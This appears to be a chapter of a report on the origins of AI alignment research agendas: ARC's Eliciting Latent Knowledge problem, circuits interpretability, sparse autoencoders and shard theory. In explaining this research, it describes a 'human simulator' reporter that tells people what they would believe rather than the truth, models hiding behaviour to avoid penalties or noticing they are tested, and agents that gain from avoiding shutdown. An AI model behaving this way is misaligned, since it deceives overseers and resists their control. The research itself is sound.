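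Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. The footage would look the same whether a sequence stopped a thief or let the thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake picture of it. But to forecast the fake footage correctly, the predictor must have accounted for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The problem is how to extract this latent knowledge.

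An obvious approach is to add a "reporter", an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers would train it on easy cases, in which people know the answer, and hope that it stays honest in hard ones. But two very different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" answers truthfully by converting the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. A "human simulator" instead predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

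| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can only label cases where they know what happened, so the training data contain nothing like the last row. Both reporters get a perfect score, and nobody can predict which one training will produce. If the people labelling the data make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher, because it copies the mistakes.

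Christiano and colleagues study such problems as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which that method would fail. For example, the builder might favour the simplest reporter that fits the data. The breaker replies that the predictor's model of the world may be vastly more complicated than a person's. A reporter that translates it could then be more complicated than one that imitates a person, and the builder's rule would select the human simulator.

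The breaker's worlds do not have to be likely, which could rule out methods that would work on real systems. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that real networks are messier than its examples, but argues that the mess probably wouldn't make honesty easier to train. It aims for a method that doesn't depend on how a future system works internally. The rule also speeds up research, since a single counterexample is enough to reject an idea.

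The problem of eliciting latent knowledge had a long history at MIRI, whose researchers called a version of it "ontology identification". In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center said that readers who thought the problem important should give those researchers significant credit. The report describes its contribution as a more precise account of the difficulty and a large set of possible approaches. Its three authors also restated the problem for neural networks, which many more people knew how to work on.

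### The prize for proposals

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new ways to train the reporter. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal could qualify without solving the problem if it survived every counterexample published so far.

ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, a total of $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. The total was slightly more than the $265,000 grant Open Philanthropy gave ARC that March. Few early-career researchers can pay strangers this much to work on their problem, and Christiano could not have done so as a student.

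Sam Marks won a prize for proposing to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the situation barely changes. Suppose a thief slides a screen showing a fake picture in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt, until the screen moves too fast for the camera to catch. Almost nothing changes in the room between the last visible attempt and the first invisible one, so a direct translator's answers should hardly change, but a human simulator would switch abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump as well.

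Most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, but several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to its researchers. Within a few weeks, outsiders using the report as a guide could therefore arrive at much of what the founders had thought of.

The Alignment Research Center did not publish the career stages of the people named in *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, but some are easy to trace. Marks, who received the largest award, $20,000, was a doctoral student in mathematics at Harvard. Jacob Hilton had a doctorate in mathematics and worked at OpenAI. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, who entered together, were at DeepMind, and Abram Demski was at MIRI. People who already had research posts or stayed in the field are the easiest to trace, so the winners as a whole may have been more junior than these examples suggest.

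Karnofsky explained in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that the contest was mostly a way of finding people to hire. ARC was worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. Karnofsky himself had almost no formal technical education, but he spent an estimated 20 to 30 hours on the contest and produced proposals that would have earned $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board. However, he had also discussed AI safety with Christiano at length and commented on drafts of the report, which most beginners could not have done.

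### After the prize, and Christiano's return

ARC had hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards solving the problem, or at least towards understanding why it was hard. Other researchers soon took up the problem. In December 2022 Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and three colleagues published a method of searching for a signal inside a language model of whether a statement is true. The method requires no human labels because it looks for a signal that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Their experiments used existing models and did not address the worst case that ARC had in mind.

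The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved towards more basic mathematics. In late 2022 it published a paper on the "presumption of independence", the practice of treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. ARC described this as central to its approach to latent knowledge at the time. By 2026 its researchers were trying to estimate how a neural network behaves on average by analysing its parts, without running it on many examples. ARC launched another public contest, this time to improve its methods on networks with random settings.

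ARC also started a team to test AI models for dangerous abilities. Beth Barnes, whose joint proposal with Nate Thomas is on ARC's list of successful entries, joined from OpenAI in 2022 to set it up. The team became the independent organisation METR in December 2023. In April 2024 Christiano became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, with Hilton as vice-president of research, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September.

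Christiano went back partly because of the limits of training on feedback. When developers penalise bad behaviour, a system may just get better at avoiding the penalty, for instance by hiding what it does. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimated a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He considered ARC's work the most promising single backup plan and thought other safety researchers undervalued it.

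ARC plans to explain, step by step, why a trained network behaves as it does, and to use the explanation to predict what it will do in new situations. At present, researchers have to run a model such as GPT-5.6 to find out how often it solves a certain kind of maths problem. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but he puts the odds below even that researchers can find them without much more effort than it took to train the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. These are personal estimates in a post that also advertises jobs at ARC. The problem of latent knowledge is still open, since the tools that might solve it don't yet exist.

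Christiano thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. He has also partly changed his mind about the 2016 essay. He now thinks that as a student he put too much weight on inventing new methods and too little on understanding how neural networks work, work he believes should make up the large majority of alignment research.

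## Interpretability: circuits and sparse autoencoders

Christiano came to think that alignment research should mostly study how neural networks work. Chris Olah had been studying that question since about 2013. In 2020 he and five colleagues at OpenAI launched the circuits agenda, which tries to explain a trained network by tracing the connections between its parts. They already knew that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which was an obstacle to this work. In December 2022 three researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety start-up in London, published a possible way to separate these responses, the sparse autoencoder. Within ten months, two other teams had used it to find meaningful parts in language models.

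### Olah's route into the subject

Olah was a first-year university student when police raided the home of a man he knew from HackLab, a community workshop in Toronto, and mistook the man's chemistry supplies for explosives. Olah took the next year off to attend the trial, which ended in acquittal. He never went back to finish a degree, as he explained in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours.

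In 2012 Olah won a Thiel Fellowship, a programme for people under 20 that gave him $100,000 to spend two years on his own projects. He thought the approval mattered more than the money, because the adults in his life stopped opposing his plans.

Olah spent about a year on 3D printers. He switched to neural networks after Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on them, gave a series of seminars in Toronto to practise the material. Nielsen treated him much like a graduate student for six months or a year. Olah also spent a week writing an email to Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field, who accepted him as a doctoral student, but Olah did not take up the place.

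After Olah gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean took him on as an intern at Google Brain, then a research group of about 30 people. The internship lasted two years. Several of his colleagues had children his age. After he joined the permanent staff, doctoral students would call him "Dr. Olah" and ask to be his interns.

Very few people were then studying what happened inside neural networks, and this became Olah's main work. In 2015 he dropped his other projects to join Alex Mordvintsev on DeepDream, a technique that gradually changes a picture until chosen neurons respond strongly to it. The strange images were popular, but they also showed what the neurons had learned. One network's image of a barbell, for instance, included the arm holding it.

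Olah wanted to build a group around his own approach to the subject. His managers at Google supported this, and they all agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for it. He moved to OpenAI, where he founded a team called Clarity.

### What "Zoom In" claimed

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that neural networks consist of understandable features (such as a curve or a floppy ear), that the connections between features form understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They called these three claims speculative and compared them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

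A feature, in their sense, corresponds to a direction, which is a particular mixture of the neurons in one layer of the network. In the simplest case, the mixture is a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them. Weights are the numbers that determine how strongly one neuron affects another.

Their examples come from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative.

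Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each neuron responds to curves at a particular angle. They get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The weights between a simple curve detector and a full one form a five-by-five grid, with one weight for each nearby position in the image. If the two detectors have the same orientation, the large positive weights trace out the curve, so the full detector responds when the simple detector detects short pieces at successive points along a longer curve. If the two have opposing orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

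Suppose each matching piece adds 1 and each opposing piece subtracts 1 (the real weights vary more). A curve with five matching pieces gives an output of 5. A shape with two matching pieces and three opposing ones gives a total of −1, so the neuron outputs zero.

To test this account, Olah and colleagues generated pictures that made the neurons respond, looked at the photographs that did so most strongly, drew artificial curves, and rotated images to see when one detector stopped responding and the next one started. They also used their explanation to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This is stronger evidence than the pictures, because someone who had misunderstood the circuit would probably have built something that didn't work. They still did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

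Other researchers doubted that networks contain such meaningful parts. Some had found that networks rely heavily on texture, so a neuron that seems to detect dogs might respond only to fur. The circuit for dog heads is evidence against this in one case. It has separate, mirrored paths for left-facing and right-facing heads, and each path suppresses the other before later neurons combine them. This structure would be unnecessary for detecting fur, eyes and a snout in any arrangement.

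The claim that different networks learn similar features had the weakest support. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in several vision networks with different designs, but they called this evidence anecdotal. If the claim is wrong, researchers can still study circuits, but they would have to start again with each important new model.

### Olah's career stage at the launch

Olah began tracing neurons through their weights in 2018 and first presented these ideas in a keynote talk in 2019. The article appeared on 10 March 2020 in *Distill*, an online journal he had helped to found. By then he had studied neural networks for about seven years.

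According to the article, Olah started the research, wrote most of the text and advised the others throughout. Gabriel Goh found the first recurring pattern in the weights, and Nick Cammarata went on to study much larger circuits and the curve detectors. Ludwig Schubert analysed another family of neurons, and he, Cammarata, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter built software for the project. All six worked at OpenAI. Career-age data is missing for the other five, so only Olah can be placed in a career-stage group.

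Olah narrowly belongs in the early-career group. His career age in 2020 was about seven if counted from his machine-learning work under the fellowship, and less if counted from his start at Google. This measure makes him look more senior than a comparable researcher with a doctorate. Someone who did a doctorate from 2013 to 2018 would have had a career age of two in 2020, with about as many years of research as Olah. Given the fellowship's age limit, he was certainly still in his twenties.

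Chris Olah had worked in alignment for about four years when he launched the circuits agenda, counting from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which he co-wrote with Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others. He told 80,000 Hours that he cared about understanding networks for safety reasons and also because he wanted to know how they worked, and the curiosity seems to have come first.

Olah's standing was high for someone without a degree. He led a team at a well-funded company, had a large readership for his explanations of machine learning, and had been asked by a university to apply for a professorship. OpenAI paid for the staff and equipment. The work probably required only modest computing, since InceptionV1 already existed and the researchers did not have to train a large model. But Olah and colleagues based their view of neurons on thousands of hours of looking at them one by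 one, which is hard to do without a salary and an employer willing to wait.

Others took up the work quickly. Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, recommended the article in a post also titled *Zoom In* and thought its claims were concrete and testable enough to build a field on. Within months the project's public chat channel had more than 300 members, though only about 20 were active. The field stayed small for some time. Anthropic (2024) estimated that it had perhaps 50 full-time positions, 17 of them on Anthropic's own team, which had hired ten people the year before.

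### Superposition

"Zoom In" also describes the main obstacle to the agenda, which is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them may be doing 25 different things.

A circuit for cars in InceptionV1 suggested how a single neuron can come to respond to unrelated things. One neuron detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and thought it allowed a network to store more features than it has neurons.

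Olah left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and helped found Anthropic, where he continued the work on language models. In September 2022 his team published "Toy Models of Superposition", which showed that superposition can arise in very small networks during training if the useful features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active.

To see why sparsity matters, suppose a layer has only two numbers in which to store three features, A, B and C. The network can give the features directions evenly spaced around a circle: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the two products and replaces a negative total with zero.

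| Active features | Numbers stored in the layer | Reading for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A, at strength 2 | 2 and 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| B, at strength 2 | −1 and 1.73 | 0, 2, 0 |
| C, at strength 2 | −1 and −1.73 | 0, 0, 2 |
| A and B, both at strength 2 | 1 and 1.73 | 1, 1, 0 |

The layer stores any one feature perfectly. When A and B are active together, they interfere, and each reads as 1 instead of 2. A network can tolerate such errors if they are rare.

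### How a sparse autoencoder works

Someone studying a real network can see the stored numbers in the middle column, but doesn't know the three directions or even that there are three. A sparse autoencoder is a way to find them.

An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input. Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text, record the activity in one layer and train the autoencoder on the recordings. They usually give its hidden layer more units than the recorded layer has numbers, so that each unit can represent one feature. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

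*loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁*

In this formula, x is the recorded activity, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and c is the list of outputs from the hidden units. The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the recording and the reconstruction. The penalty ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the hidden outputs, which are never negative, and α sets the weight of this penalty.

In the second row of the table, the layer stores −1 and 1.73. If α is 0.1, an autoencoder that has learned the three true directions can reproduce this input exactly with one active unit whose output is 2, so its loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Another autoencoder might have a unit for each stored number, one pointing left and one pointing up. It can also reproduce the input exactly, but it needs outputs of 1 and 1.73, so its loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2.73 = 0.273. The true directions give a lower loss only because of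 the penalty.

With such directions, a researcher could describe a model's activity in terms of meanings. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* gives the example of a model that produces the word "prince" because its activity mixes "royal", "male" and "young" in certain amounts. Some researchers hoped for what they called enumerative safety, which meant listing every feature in a model to guarantee that it contained nothing dangerous, such as a tendency to deceive.

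### The report from Conjecture

Three months after *Toy Models of Superposition*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge launched the sparse autoencoder agenda with Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They described it as an interim report with preliminary and incomplete results, released early so that others could use them.

Sharkey and his co-authors ran their main experiment on artificial data. They made up a set of features, twice as many as the data had dimensions, and combined a few at a time to imitate the activity of a network. Since they knew the true features, they could check whether the autoencoder found them. It recovered them almost completely, as long as the penalty was neither too weak nor too strong. It also worked when the hidden layer had up to eight times as many units as there were features, which mattered because nobody knows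 how many features a real network has. They were slightly surprised that it worked, since an autoencoder could in principle have reproduced the data well while learning the wrong features.

The method worked less well on a small language model the researchers had trained themselves. Autoencoders of different sizes often learned different features, so the researchers could not tell whether any of them were right. They also reported weak evidence that a model with a width of 256 stored more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing this number because many readers took it too seriously, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough.

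Sharkey also came to think that the penalty makes the hidden outputs systematically too small. A reader of the report illustrated this with an autoencoder that has one unit, a correct output of 2 and α = 1. An output of 2 gives a loss of 0 + 2 = 2, while an output of 1.5 gives a lower loss of 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, so training favours an output that is too small.

Some people criticised Conjecture's policy of publishing rough results quickly. Sharkey thought the outcome partly vindicated the policy, and estimated that the report had saved the field between a few days and four months. The code was proprietary, but in June 2023 other researchers published an open version of the experiment on artificial data in *Replication*. *Replication* mentions that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also reproduced the result. By then Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had all left Conjecture.

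The career-age entries for all three are blank, but their standing is a little clearer. They worked at a company that let them spend time on a speculative method, though the company was small and they did not stay long.

### Two teams in 2023

Sharkey supervised the first of the two papers that successfully applied the method to language models. His co-authors worked together more loosely than a company team would, and three of them belonged to EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that makes open language models.

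| Author | Affiliation in September 2023 | Personal funding acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Hoagy Cunningham | EleutherAI and MATS | MATS |
| Aidan Ewart | EleutherAI and Bristol AI Safety Centre | |
| Logan Riggs | EleutherAI | Long Term Future Fund |
| Robert Huben | None listed | Open Philanthropy |
| Lee Sharkey | Apollo Research | |

Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs contributed equally. Cunningham's place at MATS suggests that he was new to alignment, and grants supported at least two of the others, but none of the five authors has a career-age entry. CoreWeave gave EleutherAI computing resources for the project, and OpenAI gave credits for its models. The experiments did not need much computing, and one training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

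Cunningham and colleagues studied two small open Pythia models. To judge thousands of features, they used a method that OpenAI researchers had developed. GPT-4 read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a description of it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict where the feature would be active in other passages, and the score measured how well those predictions matched the feature's actual activity.

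On average, the features scored higher than individual neurons, random directions and the directions that standard statistical methods found. The advantage was large in the early layers but shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last. Scores varied a good deal between features. Among the first five in one layer, they ranged from 0.57, for the digit 5, to −0.11, which means that the feature's description was no help.

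The team also tested whether the features affected what the model did. One feature was active on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next. In another test, the model had to complete a sentence about Alice giving a snack to Bob. The researchers needed fewer edits to change its answer when they edited their features than when they edited directions found by a standard statistical method.

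The autoencoders' features were easier to understand than neurons, but they left out part of what the model was doing. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activity in one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next word, rose from 25 to 40.

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) a few weeks later, on 4 October. The team studied a much simpler language model but trained their autoencoders on 8 billion recordings, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham's team typically used. Their main autoencoder split 512 neurons into 4,096 features, including ones for Arabic script, Hebrew script and DNA sequences. One of the original neurons, by contrast, responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

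One co-author, Adam Jermyn, rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he could not guess what the median neuron represented. When the team replaced the neurons' activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the layer's benefit to text prediction. Another autoencoder, with 131,072 features and a weaker penalty, kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading too much into these percentages, since some of the features were probably still mixtures.

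Neel Nanda, then outside Anthropic, repeated the work on an open model. Many of his features were interpretable too, but more than half were active on fewer than one in 10,000 pieces of text. Nearly all of these rare features detected the same thing, which he could not identify.

Anthropic's paper had 24 authors. Bricken wrote the first version of the sparse autoencoder and argued for using it. He and Adly Templeton then did most of the work of improving it. Tom Henighan led the project, Carter managed the team, and Olah gave general guidance and helped write the paper. Bricken's career-age entry is blank, but he had some relevant experience from a 2022 paper on how noise leads networks to learn sparse features, which Sharkey and his co-authors had cited.

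### Who started it

The two 2023 teams worked separately, but both knew of Conjecture's report, and Bricken had commented on a draft of it. A member of Cunningham's team wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both groups had followed Sharkey's lead, but that it was unclear how directly the report had influenced Anthropic.

Anthropic was already trying out sparse autoencoders when the report appeared. In its 2022 paper, it had suggested dealing with superposition by building models without it, finding the hidden features afterwards, or combining the two. Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey's group for concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches. Anthropic later dropped the idea of building models without superposition, because neurons in such models could still have several meanings.

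By this report's definition, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge are the founders, because they were the first to publicly propose sparse autoencoders as a way to undo superposition in language models. But they took the problem from Olah's group and the mathematics from much older work.

In the 1990s the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field studied how to describe images with a few active elements from a large set, and asked whether the visual cortex does something similar. Finding such a set is now called dictionary learning. Computer scientists later applied it to the numbers that language programs use to represent words, and at least one group used a sparse autoencoder.

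Established professors applied dictionary learning to a transformer before Conjecture did. Olshausen, by then a professor at Berkeley, and Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University and a pioneer of neural networks, published such a study in 2021 with Zeyu Yun and Yubei Chen. According to Bricken and colleagues, the four looked for fewer features than the model had dimensions. They were not trying to undo superposition, which requires looking for more. Olah's group knew Olshausen and thanked him in both "Zoom In" and "Towards Monosemanticity".

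Sharkey and his co-authors launched the alignment agenda, rather than the people with the longest experience of the method. They did so soon after Olah's group had explained in public why the method might be useful. Anyone who had read the 2022 paper and knew some machine learning could try it, and Cunningham's team needed only free models and a small amount of donated computing. Olah had much less to build on. He had to choose the problem, develop the tools and persuade people that the inside of a network was worth studying, which may explain why he needed several years and a succession of patient employers.

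Large companies had more of an advantage once the method worked. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an autoencoder for a single wide layer of a big model could have about 20 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and might cost more to train than the model itself. In 2024 Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, which an independent team with one graphics processor could not have done.

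Sharkey's standing rose quickly. About two years after he published the interim report, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) set out what the field still had to solve. Sharkey was the first author, and his co-authors included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT.

### Doubts and a change of priorities

Sparse autoencoders made superposition seem less daunting. In a collection of research notes from Anthropic, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem in the field. Sharkey was more cautious, and thought the features were probably too fine-grained and might not match the distinctions the model relied on. The method also gave no simple account of how features work together, so it did not immediately let researchers return to studying circuits.

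Bricken and colleagues had noticed a sign of the first problem. Their smallest autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger one had three, and a still larger one had more. If the number of features depends on the size of the autoencoder, it is hard to tell which set the model itself uses.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported broadly similar quality scores for trained models and for models with random weights, which have learned nothing. This raised the question of whether the features reflect anything a trained model has learned. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar test by shuffling their model's weights. They found many features for single words but could make little sense of the rest, and concluded that training does create a richer structure. They had judged this by reading the features,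 whereas the later experiments used automatic scores. Such scores are evidently not enough to show that an explanation describes the model rather than the text it reads.

Practical tests were also disappointing. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and made them a lower priority. A linear probe is a much simpler tool that uses labelled examples to learn a single direction in the model's activations. However, researchers must already know what to look for when they train a probe, while an autoencoder can find features that nobody expected.

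By the end of that year, Google DeepMind's team had given up its ambition to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chose problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measured progress on test tasks. Nanda, who by then led the team, explained the change in December in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). One of its examples is Anthropic's research on whether Claude can tell that it is being tested, where adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

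Anthropic's emphasis has changed too. Amodei, its chief executive, compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track. But Anthropic now describes mapping mechanisms as its early work and says it increasingly applies its methods to real models. It says it aims to explain how models behave and to find problems that are hard to see from the outside, such as stated reasoning that differs from what a model is doing.

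Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers still work on the original problem, and lists Olah and Sharkey among them. This is at least twice Anthropic's estimate for 2024, although the two estimates may not cover the same kinds of work.

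## Shard theory and other agendas started by students

Quintin Pope was a doctoral student and Alex Turner was finishing a doctorate when they launched shard theory in 2022, while Olah and Sharkey had launched their agendas as company employees. Shard theory tries to explain how people and AI systems come to value things. Pope and Turner disagreed with much of what alignment researchers then believed, including parts of "Risks from Learned Optimization", a 2019 paper that Evan Hubinger had begun as an undergraduate.

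### How a baby comes to want juice

Pope and Turner illustrate shard theory with a baby who tastes juice. The sugar sets off a simple, inborn reward circuit, which strengthens whatever the brain had just been doing. If the baby had seen a juice pouch and reached for it, it becomes more likely to reach the next time it sees one. Later, when the baby knows its way around the room, the same process strengthens the habit of turning to look for juice that is out of sight. The result is a "shard", a piece of learned machinery that influences decisions in certain situations. The juice shard favours plans that lead to juice, but only when something brings juice to mind.

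David Udell's overview *Shard Theory* (2022) replaces the juice with a lollipop and explains why the baby ends up with many shards. The reward circuit doesn't identify which activity led to the reward, so it may strengthen nearly everything that was new in the last 30 seconds. If crying made somebody bring the lollipop closer, the crying gets stronger along with the grabbing. Random twitches fade because they don't reliably lead to sugar, but any habit that does can survive. More complicated values would form in the same way. In *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short notice from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, the reward is a friend's smile, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

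Pope and Turner expect something similar in a neural network that learns from rewards. In a June 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about alignment research, Pope called reward the chisel that shapes a system's values, which need not include wanting the reward itself.

Shard theory leads to different expectations from many older arguments about AI risk, which assumed a system that ranks all possible outcomes by a single score, called a utility function, and pursues the highest score in every situation. A person who simply maximised reward would take heroin on learning how rewarding it is. According to Udell, most people refuse because their present values count against a future in which the drug has strengthened their craving for it. Shard theory can also explain why someone on a diet hides the biscuits. Hiding them would be pointless if the person placed one fixed value on biscuits and another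 on fitness, but it makes sense if seeing a biscuit activates a shard that the rest of the person would rather leave inactive.

Pope also predicted that future AI systems would not pursue roughly the same thing in every context, because such systems would be useless. He mentioned a language model that researchers had trained too hard to sound positive. It steered conversations towards wedding parties, and when that failed, it ended the document and began a new one about a wedding party. The example supports his point about usefulness, but it also shows that training can produce a nearly single-minded system.

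The theory's practical appeal is that partial success would be worth having. If an AI has one goal and developers get it slightly wrong, the result could be worthless to people. Udell argued that if an AI has many shards and some care about people, those shards will bargain on people's behalf as the AI grows more capable.

Neither writer thought the evidence was strong. Pope said most of the theory's successes explained things people already knew about human behaviour. Udell expected the theory to fail, on general grounds, and could not explain why adults get better at learning from old mistakes without new reward or punishment.

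### Pope and Turner in 2022

Pope was at Oregon State University, where he worked with Xiaoli Fern on applying language-processing techniques to the classification of organisms and to DNA from mixed samples. Early in 2022 he took an alignment question to Turner, asking why neuroscientists, who know how the brain's reward system works, don't wire themselves up to stimulate it. Evolution could hardly have prepared people for that temptation. Turner estimated about a 5% chance that this line of thought would lead fairly directly to a solution to alignment. He decided to publicise it even though he expected to look a little silly.

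The first posts appeared in July 2022 and the main statement in September. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series with the same title as Udell's overview, also lists Charles Foster and Logan Smith as authors. According to the bylines, Turner wrote or co-wrote eleven of the twelve posts, Pope three, and Garrett Baker one. Pope and Turner are the founders because they wrote the main statement together.

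Pope and Turner were both early in their careers when they launched shard theory. Pope was still a student, and the length of his time in alignment is not recorded. Turner had begun his doctorate in 2016 and switched to alignment in early 2018, so he had worked in the field for about four years. He took a postdoctoral position at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2022.

Turner had already published a good deal. In 2018 he proposed preventing an AI from causing damage by penalising it for changes in its ability to achieve a range of randomly chosen goals. For example, an agent would be penalised for irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner, because it could no longer do anything else with the crate. In 2020 he showed the method also worked in a larger and more chaotic game.

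Turner then proved theorems about when an agent benefits from seeking power. Suppose an agent must end up in one of four states, one of which is being switched off. If its goal is random and each state is equally likely to be the best, staying on is the right choice for three goals out of four. Turner and his co-authors proved much more general results, and a leading machine-learning conference selected their paper for special mention in 2021. He later regretted that the work treated reward as the agent's goal, an assumption shard theory rejects, and he has sometimes imagined retracting the paper.

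Other people took up shard theory almost immediately. In the summer of 2022, a group called Team Shard formed within the MATS mentorship programme under the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Udell wrote his overview there in August, with comments from Pope and Turner, before the founders published their main statement. Both founders became MATS mentors within about a year.

### Genes and reflection

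Shard theory assumes that most of the brain's circuits start close to random and that people learn their values from experience. Twin and adoption studies seem to contradict this, because they find that genes explain about half of the differences between people on an average trait and roughly 40% of the differences in political values, while growing up in the same family explains surprisingly little. Critics concluded that shard theory had revived the blank-slate view of the mind.

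Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this problem with Pope, using religious observance as an example. Pope replied that he would expect almost any trait to be half genetic and half environmental. In his view, genes work mainly by setting what a person finds rewarding. Someone whose brain responds strongly to sugar will probably grow up to like sweets, even though genes contain no information about ice cream. He admitted that religion was harder to explain, but suggested that people may be born with different responses to the feeling of awe.

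Pope's reply removes the contradiction, since mathematical ability is heritable too, even though genes do not encode algebra. But the reply makes the theory harder to test, because a defender can propose a suitable inborn reward for almost any heritable value.

An experiment Pope described suggests that genes sometimes do more than set rewards. Researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to keep away from the sprayer. They then injected the rats with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer. Nothing had ever rewarded them for seeking salt. Pope adopted the researcher Steven Byrnes's explanation that genes can attach a new value to something an animal has already learned to recognise. Pope did not think this was far from ordinary reinforcement learning, but it gives genes a more direct role in values than the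 story about juice does.

Another objection is that shards might not stay separate. People who notice conflicts between their desires often think them through and settle on a principle. Udell himself wrote that shards which negotiated perfectly would behave roughly like a single utility function with a term for each shard. A sufficiently capable AI could then become a single-minded optimiser, and shard theory would describe only its early development. Some critics complained that the theory only moved the central mystery, how a bundle of habits turns into a rational planner, inside the head.

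Pope once believed that shards would make every bargain that benefited them. By 2023 he thought this would take far too much computation, because an agent would have to predict every situation it would meet before it could weight each shard correctly. He also expected any utility function that emerged to be extremely complicated, and nothing like a simple desire for money. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI's values would ever become perfectly unified, but it is less reassuring about safety, since a system with roughly unified values could still want things that people don't.

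Some researchers agreed with much of shard theory but said that neuroscientists and others had already described most of it, and that the new vocabulary made the older work harder to find.

### From mazes to language models

Turner stopped working mainly on theory at the end of 2022 because AI was advancing quickly and he was tired of arguing online. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote "Logical Induction", had also persuaded him that people would take his ideas more seriously if he first used them to do something nobody else could.

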